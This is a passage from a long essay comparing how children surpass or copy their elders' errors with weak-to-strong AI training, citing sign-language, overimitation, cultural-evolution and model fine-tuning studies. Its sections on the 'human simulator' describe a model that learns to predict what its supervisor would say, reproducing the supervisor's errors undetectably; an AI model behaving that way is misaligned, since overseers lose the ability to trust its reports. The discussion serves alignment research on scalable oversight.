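The figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. Parents reported their own children's vocabularies by watching videos of signs, and a parent who knows few signs may not notice some that the child uses. Parents who sign well may also sign more often, so the amount of signing could matter as much as its quality. The children of the most skilled parents reliably had vocabularies normal for their age, although those parents were still less fluent than native signers, so a teacher can evidently be somewhat short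 of fluent without holding a young child back.

### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Simon's parents used an established language, but deaf children in Nicaragua had none to learn and made their own. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A school for deaf children opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 pupils, and by 1983 it and a vocational school for adolescents had more than 400. The teachers tried to teach them to lip-read and speak Spanish, with little success. The pupils communicated in gestures on the buses and in the school grounds, and these gestures developed into a simple sign language. New children arrived every year and learned it from the ones already there.

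Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, studied how one piece of Nicaraguan Sign Language's grammar developed. Signers can make a sign in front of the chest or shift it to one side. In established sign languages, shifting two signs to the same place can show that they concern the same person. If "see" and "pay" are both shifted to the left, for example, the man who was seen is also the man who was paid. The researchers showed a two-minute cartoon to 24 signers and filmed each one retelling the story to a deaf friend. Thirteen of the signers had joined the community by 1983 and so represented the language that the other eleven had learned from.

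The later group used shifted signs in this way 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for the earlier group. They didn't shift signs more often for other purposes, so they had made one use more regular rather than exaggerating everything their elders did. Only signers who had joined by the age of ten improved on their elders. The later group had averaged 8 years of signing, against 14 for the earlier one, so practice can't explain their lead. However, each comparison within an age group involved just eight people, and some of the differences were barely statistically significant.

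A larger study found a similar pattern in how signers ask questions. Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022), in *From Seed to System*, compared 34 Nicaraguan signers from three successive groups with 16 hearing people who did not sign. When asking questions such as "where?" or "how many?", the hearing speakers used various facial expressions but rarely furrowed their brows. In the first group of signers, a furrowed brow was already the most common expression. In the second, its use rose sharply and it became a regular way to mark a question. Older signers in Nicaragua often did not adopt the changes that younger signers made to the language, which suggests that the changes came from how children learn.

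These cases support the first view better than Simon's does in that they involve many children, who produced something more systematic than any of their elders had. But they are weaker support in another respect, because there was no correct version to recover. A furrowed brow is no truer a way to mark a question than a raised one, which some other sign languages use. Arguably, the older signers intended to be understood, and a regular grammar served this intention better. But a learner who only increased consistency would also have served it. A shared convention works whichever form people settle on, whereas a false belief doesn't become useful in that way when more people hold it.

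### Failed attempts

Better evidence that children can recover an intention comes from *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995). The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something with an object, so they never saw the right action. For example, the adult would try to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, but a hand would slip off one end. Other children saw the adult succeed. Control groups either saw no demonstration or saw the adult handle the objects without attempting the action.

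The children who had seen only failures pulled the toy apart about as often as those who had seen it done, and much more often than the control groups. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same movements as the failing adult, and the children who watched it did not complete the action. This suggests that the children in the first experiment were responding to what the adult was trying to do, and not only to the toy's shape or the motion.

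A majority vote cannot explain this result, because these children saw only failures, whereas Simon saw the correct form of most verbs more often than any wrong one. The children followed the adult's intent even though every label was wrong, so they recovered it in the full sense. The result does not show that they could have corrected an adult's beliefs, because the adult knew how the toy worked and the children were the less capable party.

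The children could also see the adult's hand slip off the toy, which showed them that he hadn't finished. Honest errors seldom provide such a clue. The farmer who ploughs straight up and down the hillside shows no sign of failing, because he thinks he is doing it properly. His daughter can learn from watching him that he wants a good field, but she has to know something about soil to see that his method is wrong. A weak supervisor's labels are more like the farmer's ploughing. A label of 55 per cent at least suggests doubt, but a wrong label of 95 per cent looks the same as a right one.

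## The view that heirs copy their elders' errors

The second view is that learners copy their elders' mistakes along with what is correct, even mistakes they could notice. If capable people do this, a capable AI model may too, because its training rewards it for matching its supervisor's labels, right or wrong. Inherited prejudice is the familiar human example, but copying is easier to measure in practical tasks, where an experimenter knows which steps are useless.

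### Predicting what the supervisor would say

Training a model on a person's labels can teach it to predict what that person would say rather than report what is true. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 pieces of computer code for safety and misjudges 100 of them. A model that always reports the truth matches 900 of the labels, while a model that predicts the reviewer matches all 1,000, so training favours predicting the reviewer. Burns and colleagues take this worry from theoretical work by Christiano and colleagues (2022), who called such a model a "human simulator". That work was about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model that surpasses people to report what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions.

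A human simulator would be hard to detect. People can check it only on questions they know the answer to, and it would answer those correctly. Where people are wrong, its answers would look right to them.

Defenders of the first view reply that brief fine-tuning favours right answers because they take less new learning, but this depends on the supervisor. Burns and colleagues used small language models as supervisors, and the students' pretraining may have taught them little about the weaknesses of such models. Earlier work on distillation had found it surprisingly hard to make one network match another's predictions, even when it had enough capacity to do so.

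A language model's pretraining consists largely of predicting text that people wrote, and it can't do this well without learning which mistakes people make. If an essay begins with a pupil's claim that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones, the most likely continuation builds on the error. By the time developers train the model on human labels, it may already represent what people would say as clearly as it represents the truth. It could then learn to imitate people as easily as it could learn to answer correctly. Burns and colleagues call this problem "imitation saliency".

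Their results give the worry some support. With artificial supervisors that made different kinds of errors, the students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. The confidence loss could still help when the errors were easy to imitate. But these tests do not show how a model would respond to the mistakes of real people, which it has seen many times in pretraining.

### Children who copy useless steps

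The best-known human evidence for this view is overimitation, the copying of steps that do nothing to bring about the result. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) gave the same puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. The box had one hole in the top and another in the front. The demonstrator removed a bolt from the top and pushed a stick into the hole, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward.

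One version of the box was opaque, so the learner could not tell that the top hole was useless. The other was transparent, with the barrier in plain view. Each learner tried both versions, and the researchers counted how often the stick went into the useless hole, as a share of all the times the learner inserted it. The medians were:

| Learners | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
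| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque and they could not see what the step did, but mostly dropped it when the box was transparent. Those who started with the transparent box kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque. The children copied the step about equally with either box. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so the researchers tried to remove any pressure to copy. In the main study, she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and then left the room.

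Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, first trained children to spot useless steps. An adult took a toy dinosaur out of familiar containers, for example by tapping a plastic jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid. He asked the child which actions he had needed, praised right answers and corrected most of the wrong ones. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again with a useless step, and left the room so that the child could try.

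The 63 children, aged three to five, were far more likely to use the useless parts than children who had not watched the adult open the objects. The odds ratios for the three objects were 5.1, 21.9 and 147. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 per cent of the children who had not watched used a useless part, odds ratios of 5.1 and 147 would mean that 36 and 94 per cent of those who had watched used one. Children who did best in the training copied as much as the others.

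The children kept copying even after the experiment seemed to be over. The adult gave each child a prize, pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready for someone else. On two of the three objects, the children copied about as often as before. On the third they copied less, but still used the unnecessary part four times as often as children who had never watched the adult. In a separate test, the adult warned 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. They copied about as often as children who had received no warning, though with only about 15 children per object, the researchers could have missed a moderate drop.

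The children who had not watched an adult make this study relevant to weak-to-strong training. They rarely touched the useless parts, so children of this age could evidently open the objects efficiently without help, and watching an adult made them less efficient. Something similar happened to some of Burns and colleagues' chess models, which solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning on a much weaker supervisor's moves than before. Neither team makes this comparison. The children's copying is more surprising in one respect, because the adult had asked them only to get the turtle out, whereas the chess models were trained to match their supervisor's moves.

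However, children do not copy everything. Horner and Whiten describe an earlier study in which three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator said "Oops". This fits Meltzoff's finding that toddlers who watched an adult try and fail to do something did what the adult had intended. But a child who ignores accidents and copies whatever looks deliberate will also copy honest mistakes, such as the farmer's ploughing.

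### Confusion or convention

Researchers disagree about why children copy useless steps, and the answer affects how much overimitation supports this view. Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be necessary for the result. In their test, an adult did something useless to one half of an object and took a toy turtle out of the other half. When a connector joined the halves, the children often copied the useless action. When a gap separated them, so that the action could have affected the turtle's half only at a distance, the children did not perform it detectably more often than children who had not watched the adult. If they had simply wanted to copy the adult, they should have copied the action in both cases.

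On this account, the children are misapplying a sensible habit. The workings of many tools and devices are hidden, so a child who copied only the steps she understood would learn to use very few of them. She does better to copy everything an adult does on purpose, even if she picks up an occasional useless step. But the habit helps only while the adult usually knows better, so it suits a five-year-old learning from her parents much more than an heir who already knows more than her elder.

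Others think that children know the step is useless but copy it for social reasons, perhaps to be like the adult or because they take the step to be a custom. Clinking glasses, for example, does nothing to the drink, but a child who leaves it out for that reason has misunderstood the custom. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a version of this account in which the child assumes that everyone ought to perform the step. If the adult meant to convey this, copying the step follows the adult's intent, so it counts as recovery.

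There is good evidence that social motives influence copying. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) describes an earlier study in which children aged four and five saw one person open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. The children tended to use the efficient method when they were alone, but were more likely to use the inefficient one when the person who had shown it was in the room. They evidently knew the better method and chose when to use it.

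But a wish to please the demonstrator cannot fully explain overimitation. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, where a researcher posing as a visitor opened it with some useless steps as members of the public approached. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied all the useless steps, although nobody was teaching them and they did not know they were in an experiment. Because adults did this too, overimitation is harder to dismiss as a childish mistake.

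Whether children copy useless steps also depends on the task. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017) report in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* that about 60 per cent of overimitation studies to that point had used Horner and Whiten's box design, in which a single stick is used for both the useful and the useless steps. They gave children a more practical problem, getting a small toy animal out of a bottle by bending a pipe-cleaner into a hook. The children had all failed to solve it by themselves. When an adult then showed them how, but also looped a piece of string around the bottle for no reason, only about a third copied the looping.

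In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021) used the same problem to look for signs of confusion. They gave 131 French and German children, aged nine and ten, a minute to solve it, and 69 per cent succeeded. All the children then watched a video of an adult who performed a useless step before making the hook. When they tried again, 74 copied the useless step. Children who had failed at first were more likely to copy it, as one would expect if copying comes partly from not knowing how the task works. A smile from the adult at the end of the video made no detectable difference.

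Confusion does not explain all of the copying in this study either. Only about 41 children had failed at first, so at least 33 of the 74 who copied had already got the reward out without the useless step. That is more than a third of the children who had succeeded. They had little reason to think the step was necessary, but the experimenter stayed in the room, and they may have taken the video as a request to include it. Compared with the preschoolers in earlier studies, these children are closer to an heir who knows better.

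The study also found more copying when the adult used the pipe-cleaner for both steps than when the useless step involved the string. The researchers suggest that when a tool is useful in one step, the other step done with it looks useful too. However, the useless step also differed between the two versions (a loop in the pipe-cleaner or a circle of string around the bottle), so the number of tools may not explain the result.

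Another experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first. Once they knew the task had more than one solution, they preferred to copy the kind ones. So children may copy by default when they know only one way to do something, and copy based on how they feel about the demonstrator when they know several.

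The idea that children are learning customs has also failed one test. Rizvanović and colleagues expected children to copy a useless step more faithfully if two adults performed it together, because joint action looks more like a custom. They tested 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest and found similar rates of copying whether one adult or two had performed the step. Each of the four groups had only about 25 children, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

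For weak-to-strong training, it matters whether a learner who copies an error still knows the right answer. A confused child believes something false, but a child who copies for social reasons could still do the task efficiently if asked. Burns and colleagues' linear probe sometimes read the right answer from a student model that gave a wrong one, which suggests that a student model can be more like the second child. A student's wrong answers therefore do not prove that it has lost the right ones. The resemblance is only in the result, since the model, as far as anyone knows, has no wish to fit in.

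### A wheel and its inherited theories

A useless step usually wastes a few seconds of a learner's time. An inherited belief about how something works can do more damage, because it affects what the heir tries next. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. French university students moved weights along a wheel's four spokes to get it down a sloping track as fast as possible. They worked one after another in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student saw the last two designs and how fast they had gone.

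The wheels improved along the chains without the students understanding them any better. On the students' last attempts, the wheels averaged 124 metres per hour for the first students in the chains and 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. The researchers also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 out of ten and the fifth students 4.5.

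In 14 further chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. Such a wheel can be made faster on two principles. Weights close to the centre make it easier to spin, and weights placed off balance can give it a better start. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, 32 mentioned only one of these principles, 18 mentioned neither, and six mentioned both.

The theories narrowed what the students tried. Those who had read that weights should be near the centre built mostly compact, balanced wheels, while those who had read about balance built mostly lopsided ones. Each group understood its inherited principle better than students without a theory did, but understood the other principle worse. The narrow range of designs probably caused this gap, since students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had it too.

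This supports the second view in one respect. The heirs had five attempts each and could have tested designs that their predecessor's theory left out, but mostly didn't. However, the theories were usually incomplete or irrelevant rather than the opposite of the truth, and wheels improved about as fast with them as without them. The heirs were also no more capable than their elders, since all were students from the same city. They also had some understanding of what they were doing. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, said that an imperfect understanding of technology is still an understanding, and pointed out that the students had avoided pointless changes.

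The experiment has no close counterpart in basic weak-to-strong training, where the student fits the labels it gets without trying anything out. It is more relevant to AI systems that run their own experiments, because a person's partial theory could limit what those systems look for.

### Anxious parents and mathematics homework

The wheel and the puzzle boxes are laboratory tasks, but Maloney, Ramirez and colleagues (2015) studied ordinary homework in *Intergenerational Effects of Parents’ Math Anxiety on Children’s Math Achievement and Anxiety*. They tested 438 American first and second graders, about seven years old on average, near the beginning and end of a school year. They asked the parents how anxious mathematics made them and how often they helped with mathematics homework.

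Children learned less mathematics that year when anxious parents helped them often, but parents' anxiety made no detectable difference when the parents helped less often. Among children who were helped often, each additional point of parental anxiety on a five-point scale went with about 3 points less progress on the mathematics test. That is a considerable difference, since children gained only 12 or 13 points over the year on average. The estimate is rough, though, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to nearly 5. The children who learned less also tended to be more anxious about mathematics by the end of the year.

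The researchers did not assign parents to help more or less, so they can't be sure that the help caused the harm. Parents may help more when a child is struggling. But the result held after the researchers controlled for the children's scores at the start of the year and, separately, for the parents' education and the teachers' own knowledge and anxiety. There was no such pattern for reading. Genes alone also don't easily explain the result, because children inherit their parents' genes whether or not the parents help with homework.

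It is less clear what the parents were passing on. Most adults can add and subtract numbers under 20, so they were probably not teaching many wrong answers. Maloney and colleagues suggest that anxious parents may get frustrated, say that mathematics is useless, or insist on methods that conflict with the teacher's. Later studies fit the idea that how parents help matters. *Controlling-supportive homework help partially explains the relation between parents' math anxiety and children's achievement* (Retanal, Johnston and Di Lonardo Burr, 2021) traces part of the link to whether parents are controlling or supportive when they help. In *Parents' daily involvement in children's math homework and activities* (2022), 483 American parents reported on their help every day for 12 days. The more negative feeling the help involved, the worse their children's motivation and achievement in mathematics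 were a year later, though the associations were modest.

This is weak evidence that children copy errors, but better evidence that more help from a poor teacher can be worse than less. Similarly, when Burns and colleagues' student models overfit to weak labels, further training often lowered their accuracy. Neither team makes this comparison, and it is loose. The student models got worse at the task, whereas the children of anxious parents still improved, only more slowly. Unlike seven-year-olds, the models were also more capable than their supervisors from the start.

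The machine evidence is stronger on this point because the researchers could score the same student many times during training, and could change the training to see what happened. On the language tasks with large gaps, the confidence loss removed much of the damage from training past the best moment. Stopping at that moment would have raised PGR by only about 0.05, a third of the gain with naive fine-tuning. A comparable study of homework would have to assign some anxious parents to help less, or differently, and test their children several times during the year.

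## The view that human heirs succeed by means a student model lacks

On the third view, people surpass their elders largely by means that are missing when one strong model trains on one weak model's labels. If so, human history gives little reason for either confidence or alarm about weak-to-strong training. Human communities can compare many teachers and learners and keep what the best of them do. Children also have minds that evolved among people and respond to human upbringing. Both arguments long predate weak-to-strong training, so applying them to it is an inference.

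### Copying the best of many elders

A skill can improve over the generations even if most people who learn it end up worse than the person they copied. The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, showed how with a simple model. In it, N learners all try to copy the most skilled elder. They see only what the expert does and have to guess at the rest, so most of them fall short. But their results vary, and now and then a lucky mistake or a successful experiment makes a learner better than the expert. The next generation then copies the best of these learners. The model gives:

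average change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The loss in copying, α, is how far the learners' most common result falls below the best elder's skill. The spread of the learners' results is β, N is the number of learners, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 0.577 appears because Henrich assumes a lopsided distribution, in which a long tail of unusually good results pulls the average above the most common result.

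In the formula, the best elder is ahead of the average elder by β × ln N. This lead grows with group size because a larger group usually contains someone more exceptional. The average learner falls short of the best elder by α − 0.577β. Average skill rises if this shortfall is smaller than the best elder's lead.

Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. Only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the best elder, and the average learner falls 6.4 points short. In a community of 1,000 learners, the best elder is 6.9 points above average, so average skill rises by about half a point per generation. In a community of 100, the best elder is 4.6 points above average, so average skill falls by about 1.8 points per generation. Average skill holds steady in a community of about 616.

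Henrich also considers learners who each copy just one person. On average they pick someone of average skill and lose some of that skill in copying, so skill declines. This is the part of the model most like weak-to-strong training, which has one supervisor and one student. The model also weakens an argument for the first view, because it shows that a community can advance while almost every heir does worse than the elder she copied. So the fact that people today have far better tools than their distant ancestors does not show that heirs usually improve on their elders.

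But by the same formula, if α is less than 0.577β, the average learner surpasses the elder even when N is 1. Henrich accepts that people may be able to improve very simple skills through their own experience, but he thinks this is unusual because communities soon use up the easy improvements. His learners are no more capable than their elders were, whereas Burns and colleagues' student models were more capable than their only supervisor and usually outperformed it. So selection may explain how human technology improved, but a strong student can evidently surpass a teacher without it.

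### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians had made things that their descendants did not. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

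The model can account for both trends. Isolation reduced the number of people anyone could learn from, and Henrich estimates only about 800 to 1,000 learners by the time of European contact. That could be too few to maintain a skill that is hard to copy, but enough to keep improving an easier one.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the result depends on learners copying the best elder. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or did whatever was most common, population size made no difference. The critics argued from field studies that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. They added that a community that loses its most gifted members could compensate by practising more.

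Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied later that year that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best elder a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes:

average change in skill = p × [−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)]

With p at zero, skill does not grow at any population size, as the critics found. With any p above zero, skill changes more slowly than before, but the break-even size is still 616. This version generously assumes that children copy their parents without any loss. If copying a parent is as hard as copying anyone else, roughly 616 people have to copy the best elder, so the break-even size rises to about 1,230 learners when only half of them do so.

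Much therefore depends on how often people look beyond their parents for a better teacher. Henrich and his co-authors cite evidence that people do this most where skill varies a lot, as when Aka foragers learn from great hunters. Baka parents were found to take little part in their children's subsistence activities, which also counts against the idea that children learn mainly from parents, but doesn't show that the children sought out the most skilled people.

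The two sides also disagree about how to test the model. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies that found no link between the size of a population and the complexity of its tools. The model's defenders reply that these studies counted inhabitants, whereas the model concerns people who share information, including those in neighbouring groups. That is a fair reading, but it makes the model hard to test on the distant past, since nobody knows who shared information with whom. Even the Tasmanian losses are in doubt. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of the archaeology which argues that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but still made more complex things, such as canoes and clothes.

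### Choosing a teacher in the laboratory

Researchers have also tested these ideas with chains of volunteers, as in the wheel experiment, with mixed results. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found that successive generations solved more pieces of a puzzle if they could see three partly finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not if they could see only one. A review, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, describes a similar result for tasks such as tying complex knots, where chains whose members could learn from five people did markedly better than chains whose members could learn from one. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed another experiment that had seemed to favour larger groups and concluded that the larger groups had done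 worse.

Fay and colleagues had 543 students make paper planes. In chains where each student saw one earlier plane, the planes of the eighth generation flew 1.2 metres further than those of the first. In chains where each student saw two or four, flight distance did not detectably improve. These students had better examples available, but they could not avoid seeing the bad ones too, and they copied less accurately. The researchers suspect that several planes were too much to keep in mind at once.

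Having more teachers may therefore help only if learners can pick out the good ones. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 3,450 people in 20 populations. Participants had to work out the hidden order of six images by comparing two at a time, and earned more for using fewer comparisons. Participants in only half of the populations could see how well members of the previous generation had done before choosing whom to learn from.

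Two strategies became common. The one that is easier to teach uses the same 15 comparisons every time. In the harder one, each comparison depends on the earlier results, and sometimes only five are needed. The harder strategy came to dominate eight of the ten populations that could choose teachers by their scores, while the easier one dominated nine of the ten that could not. Even with a high-scoring teacher, 65 per cent of learners did not become high scorers. This is close to Henrich's model, in which most learners fall short but the best method survives because later learners seek out the few who mastered it.

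However, about two fifths of the improvement came without any selection of teachers by results. On a scale where 1 was the best possible result, people in the first generation, who had no teachers, averaged 0.33. Later generations averaged 0.40 without information about their teachers' scores and 0.49 with it.

### Selection among models

AI developers can also use selection by training many versions of a model and keeping the best, so a student model need not be as isolated as it is in the basic experiment. In Anthropic's 2026 study, the copies of Claude shared their results, which made them more like a community of learners than a single pupil. But they relied on scores based on correct answers, and people overseeing a more capable model will often lack those answers.

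In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared different kinds of selection in language models with 7 billion parameters. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these to produce the next generation. They measured how consistently the passages expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. Without selection, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding 30 per cent of the passages at random did not keep the score up. It stayed up only when the researchers kept the best 70 per cent, using another model to judge whether each passage was coherent and whether a reader could recover its content.

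So selection can preserve something in machines that transmission alone would lose, much as it did in Thompson and colleagues' populations. The main judge, with 13 billion parameters, was stronger than the models it judged, whereas people overseeing a model that surpasses them would be weaker than the model. Guo and colleagues' result also held with Flan-T5-XL, a judge smaller than the models, so the judge may not always have to be stronger. But it is easier to tell whether a passage makes sense than whether a difficult claim in it is true, and a judge who shares the supervisor's misconceptions may even pick the model that repeats them.

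### The lever and the machinery

Selection cannot explain every case in which a human heir surpasses an elder. Simon mostly surpassed his parents, although they were his only teachers and nobody had selected him from a larger group of learners. But Simon was a human child, so he may have had ways of learning that a student model lacks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, explained why this might matter in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a television story in which a spaceship crew captures an alien ship that can dematerialize. The captain takes its control lever back to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they propose to produce a kind AI by giving it kind parents. He argues that a good upbringing works on children because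 evolution has equipped them to respond to it.

In Yudkowsky's view, people overlook this because upbringing is visible and varies from child to child, while the inborn machinery is hidden and much the same in everyone. He compares it to an animal that grows a fur coat when the weather turns cold. Growing fur only in the cold takes more complex genes than growing it all the time, even though the cold seems to produce the fur. The inborn response also isn't always to imitate. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a full language with its own grammar.

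If Yudkowsky is right, what an heir learns depends on the heir's inborn tendencies as well as the lesson. Simon and the young Nicaraguan signers made their elders' signing more regular, but a learner with different tendencies might have changed it in some other way, or not at all. A human parent's success would then be poor evidence of what a machine would learn from the same teaching.

The main reply is that AI has changed since 2008. Yudkowsky was criticising projects in which programmers entered facts by hand, and he doubted that anyone would write a child's emotional responses into a program line by line. Today's language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people responding to kindness, insults and instruction. Pretraining may therefore supply some of what he thought was missing. But a model that can predict how a person would respond to kindness does not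 necessarily respond that way itself.

### How far models learn as people do

Some human learning habits may not depend on human nature. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment with quantifiers, words and phrases such as "all" and "at least three". "At least three" is monotone because if at least three pupils passed with top marks, then at least three pupils passed. "Exactly three" is not monotone because if exactly three pupils passed with top marks, others may have passed with lower marks. Simple quantifiers in human languages are almost always monotone. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had small neural networks learn randomly generated quantifiers and teach them to new networks, with ten networks in each of 300 generations. Individual networks had a bias towards monotone quantifiers, and repeated teaching strengthened it. These networks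 were far simpler than a language model and began with randomly generated quantifiers, so this particular bias requires neither human genes nor human writing.

One account of why people regularize language is that they cannot remember all the rare forms they come across. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that neural networks with less capacity also develop more regular languages. If limited memory is why children regularize, a larger student model might regularize less.

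Larger language models also resemble people in some ways. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the models lost rare forms before common ones, and the relationship between a form's frequency and how quickly it disappeared closely matched a curve from human data (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). However, these models had already learned from human text, so they may have picked up human patterns of use without learning the way humans do.

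Invented languages avoid much of this difficulty, because a model cannot have read them before. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated an experiment in which people learned nine made-up nouns. Some of the nouns took a regular plural ending, "-ka", and each of the others had an irregular one. The learners then had to give plurals for new nouns. The models, OpenAI's gpt-4o and o3-mini, learned from examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. The figures show how often each group used "-ka":

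| | Five of nine nouns regular | Three of nine nouns regular |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the lessons | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults and o3-mini used the ending about as often as they had seen it. Children treated it as a rule when most of the nouns were regular, and mostly abandoned it when they weren't. How often gpt-4o used the ending also differed sharply between the two lessons, but it used it much less than children did in both, and never consistently through a whole test.

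A second task asked participants and models to judge whether sentences in another invented language were grammatical, and neither model behaved much like people. The human participants made fewer mistakes as the test went on, while the models did not improve, and o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, including the correct ones. This is only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training, because both models are now well behind the best and learning from a prompt may differ from fine-tuning.

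Still, the difference between adults and children in the first task matters for the comparison with human heirs, because only the Nicaraguan signers who started young improved on their elders' grammar. A student model that learned like the adults and o3-mini would keep its supervisor's inconsistencies in roughly the proportions it was shown.

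## Which errors pass from teacher to learner

The three views first disagree about which of a teacher's errors the learner adopts. On the first view, a capable learner drops most of them, and on the second, it keeps them. Burns and colleagues looked for what makes the difference by creating supervisors with chosen patterns of error. They saw both outcomes, even with equally accurate supervisors.

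### Supervisors with invented errors

In one set of tests, the researchers began with the correct answers to a task's language questions and flipped some of them to make wrong labels. They always flipped as many as a real weak model had got wrong, so every set of labels for a task was equally accurate. Only the location of the errors differed:

| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those a small model really got wrong |
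| Random | Some picked at random |
| Longest prompt | Those for the longest questions |
| Shortest prompt | Those for the shortest questions |
| Strong model unsure | Those where a strong model trained on correct answers was least confident |
| Strong model sure | Those where that model was right and most confident |

The students' results varied widely with the type of error. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. When the errors were on the longest questions, students started copying them much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors, because "give the wrong answer if the question is long" is an easy rule to learn. Results with a real weak model's errors fell between these two. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its student will do.

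A second test controlled how easily the student could copy its supervisor. The researchers recorded a mid-sized model's internal activity as it read science questions, as a long list of numbers for each question, and fitted linear probes to these lists. The supervisor's probe used only the first part of each list, while the student's could use all of it, so the student could match the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the rest. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student barely improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

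They also mixed the two kinds of error by taking one of these supervisors and flipping some of its labels at random. The student dropped the errors added by the flipping but kept the supervisor's own, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flipping. For example, if the supervisor was right 80 per cent of the time and the flipping reduced this to 70, the student would get back to only about 80.

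The most extreme test made it trivial for the student to copy its supervisor. The researchers added a sentence to every question stating what the supervisor thought the answer was, then asked the student for its own opinion. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the same tasks without the added sentence. The confidence loss had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but here it raised the average to only 0.046, although it still helped noticeably on several tasks. Nobody would train a model this way in practice, but a human simulator, which can predict its supervisor's every answer, would be in much the same position.

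Random errors do little harm, and Burns and colleagues added some to the labels to hide the supervisor's pattern. The students imitated their supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end. The mixed test would lead us to expect this, because the random errors hide the pattern without removing it.

A human supervisor is likely to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. A developer could therefore train only on the labels the supervisor is surest of. Burns and colleagues tested this by keeping only the most confident 5 to 20 per cent of labels. The filtering helped when only about 60 per cent of the original labels were right, but it stopped helping once 70 to 80 per cent were.

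Leaving out the hard questions can also keep a student from learning to solve them, even when every label it sees is correct. The researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models got better at puzzles overall, but on hard ones they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Splitting the supervisor's error in two

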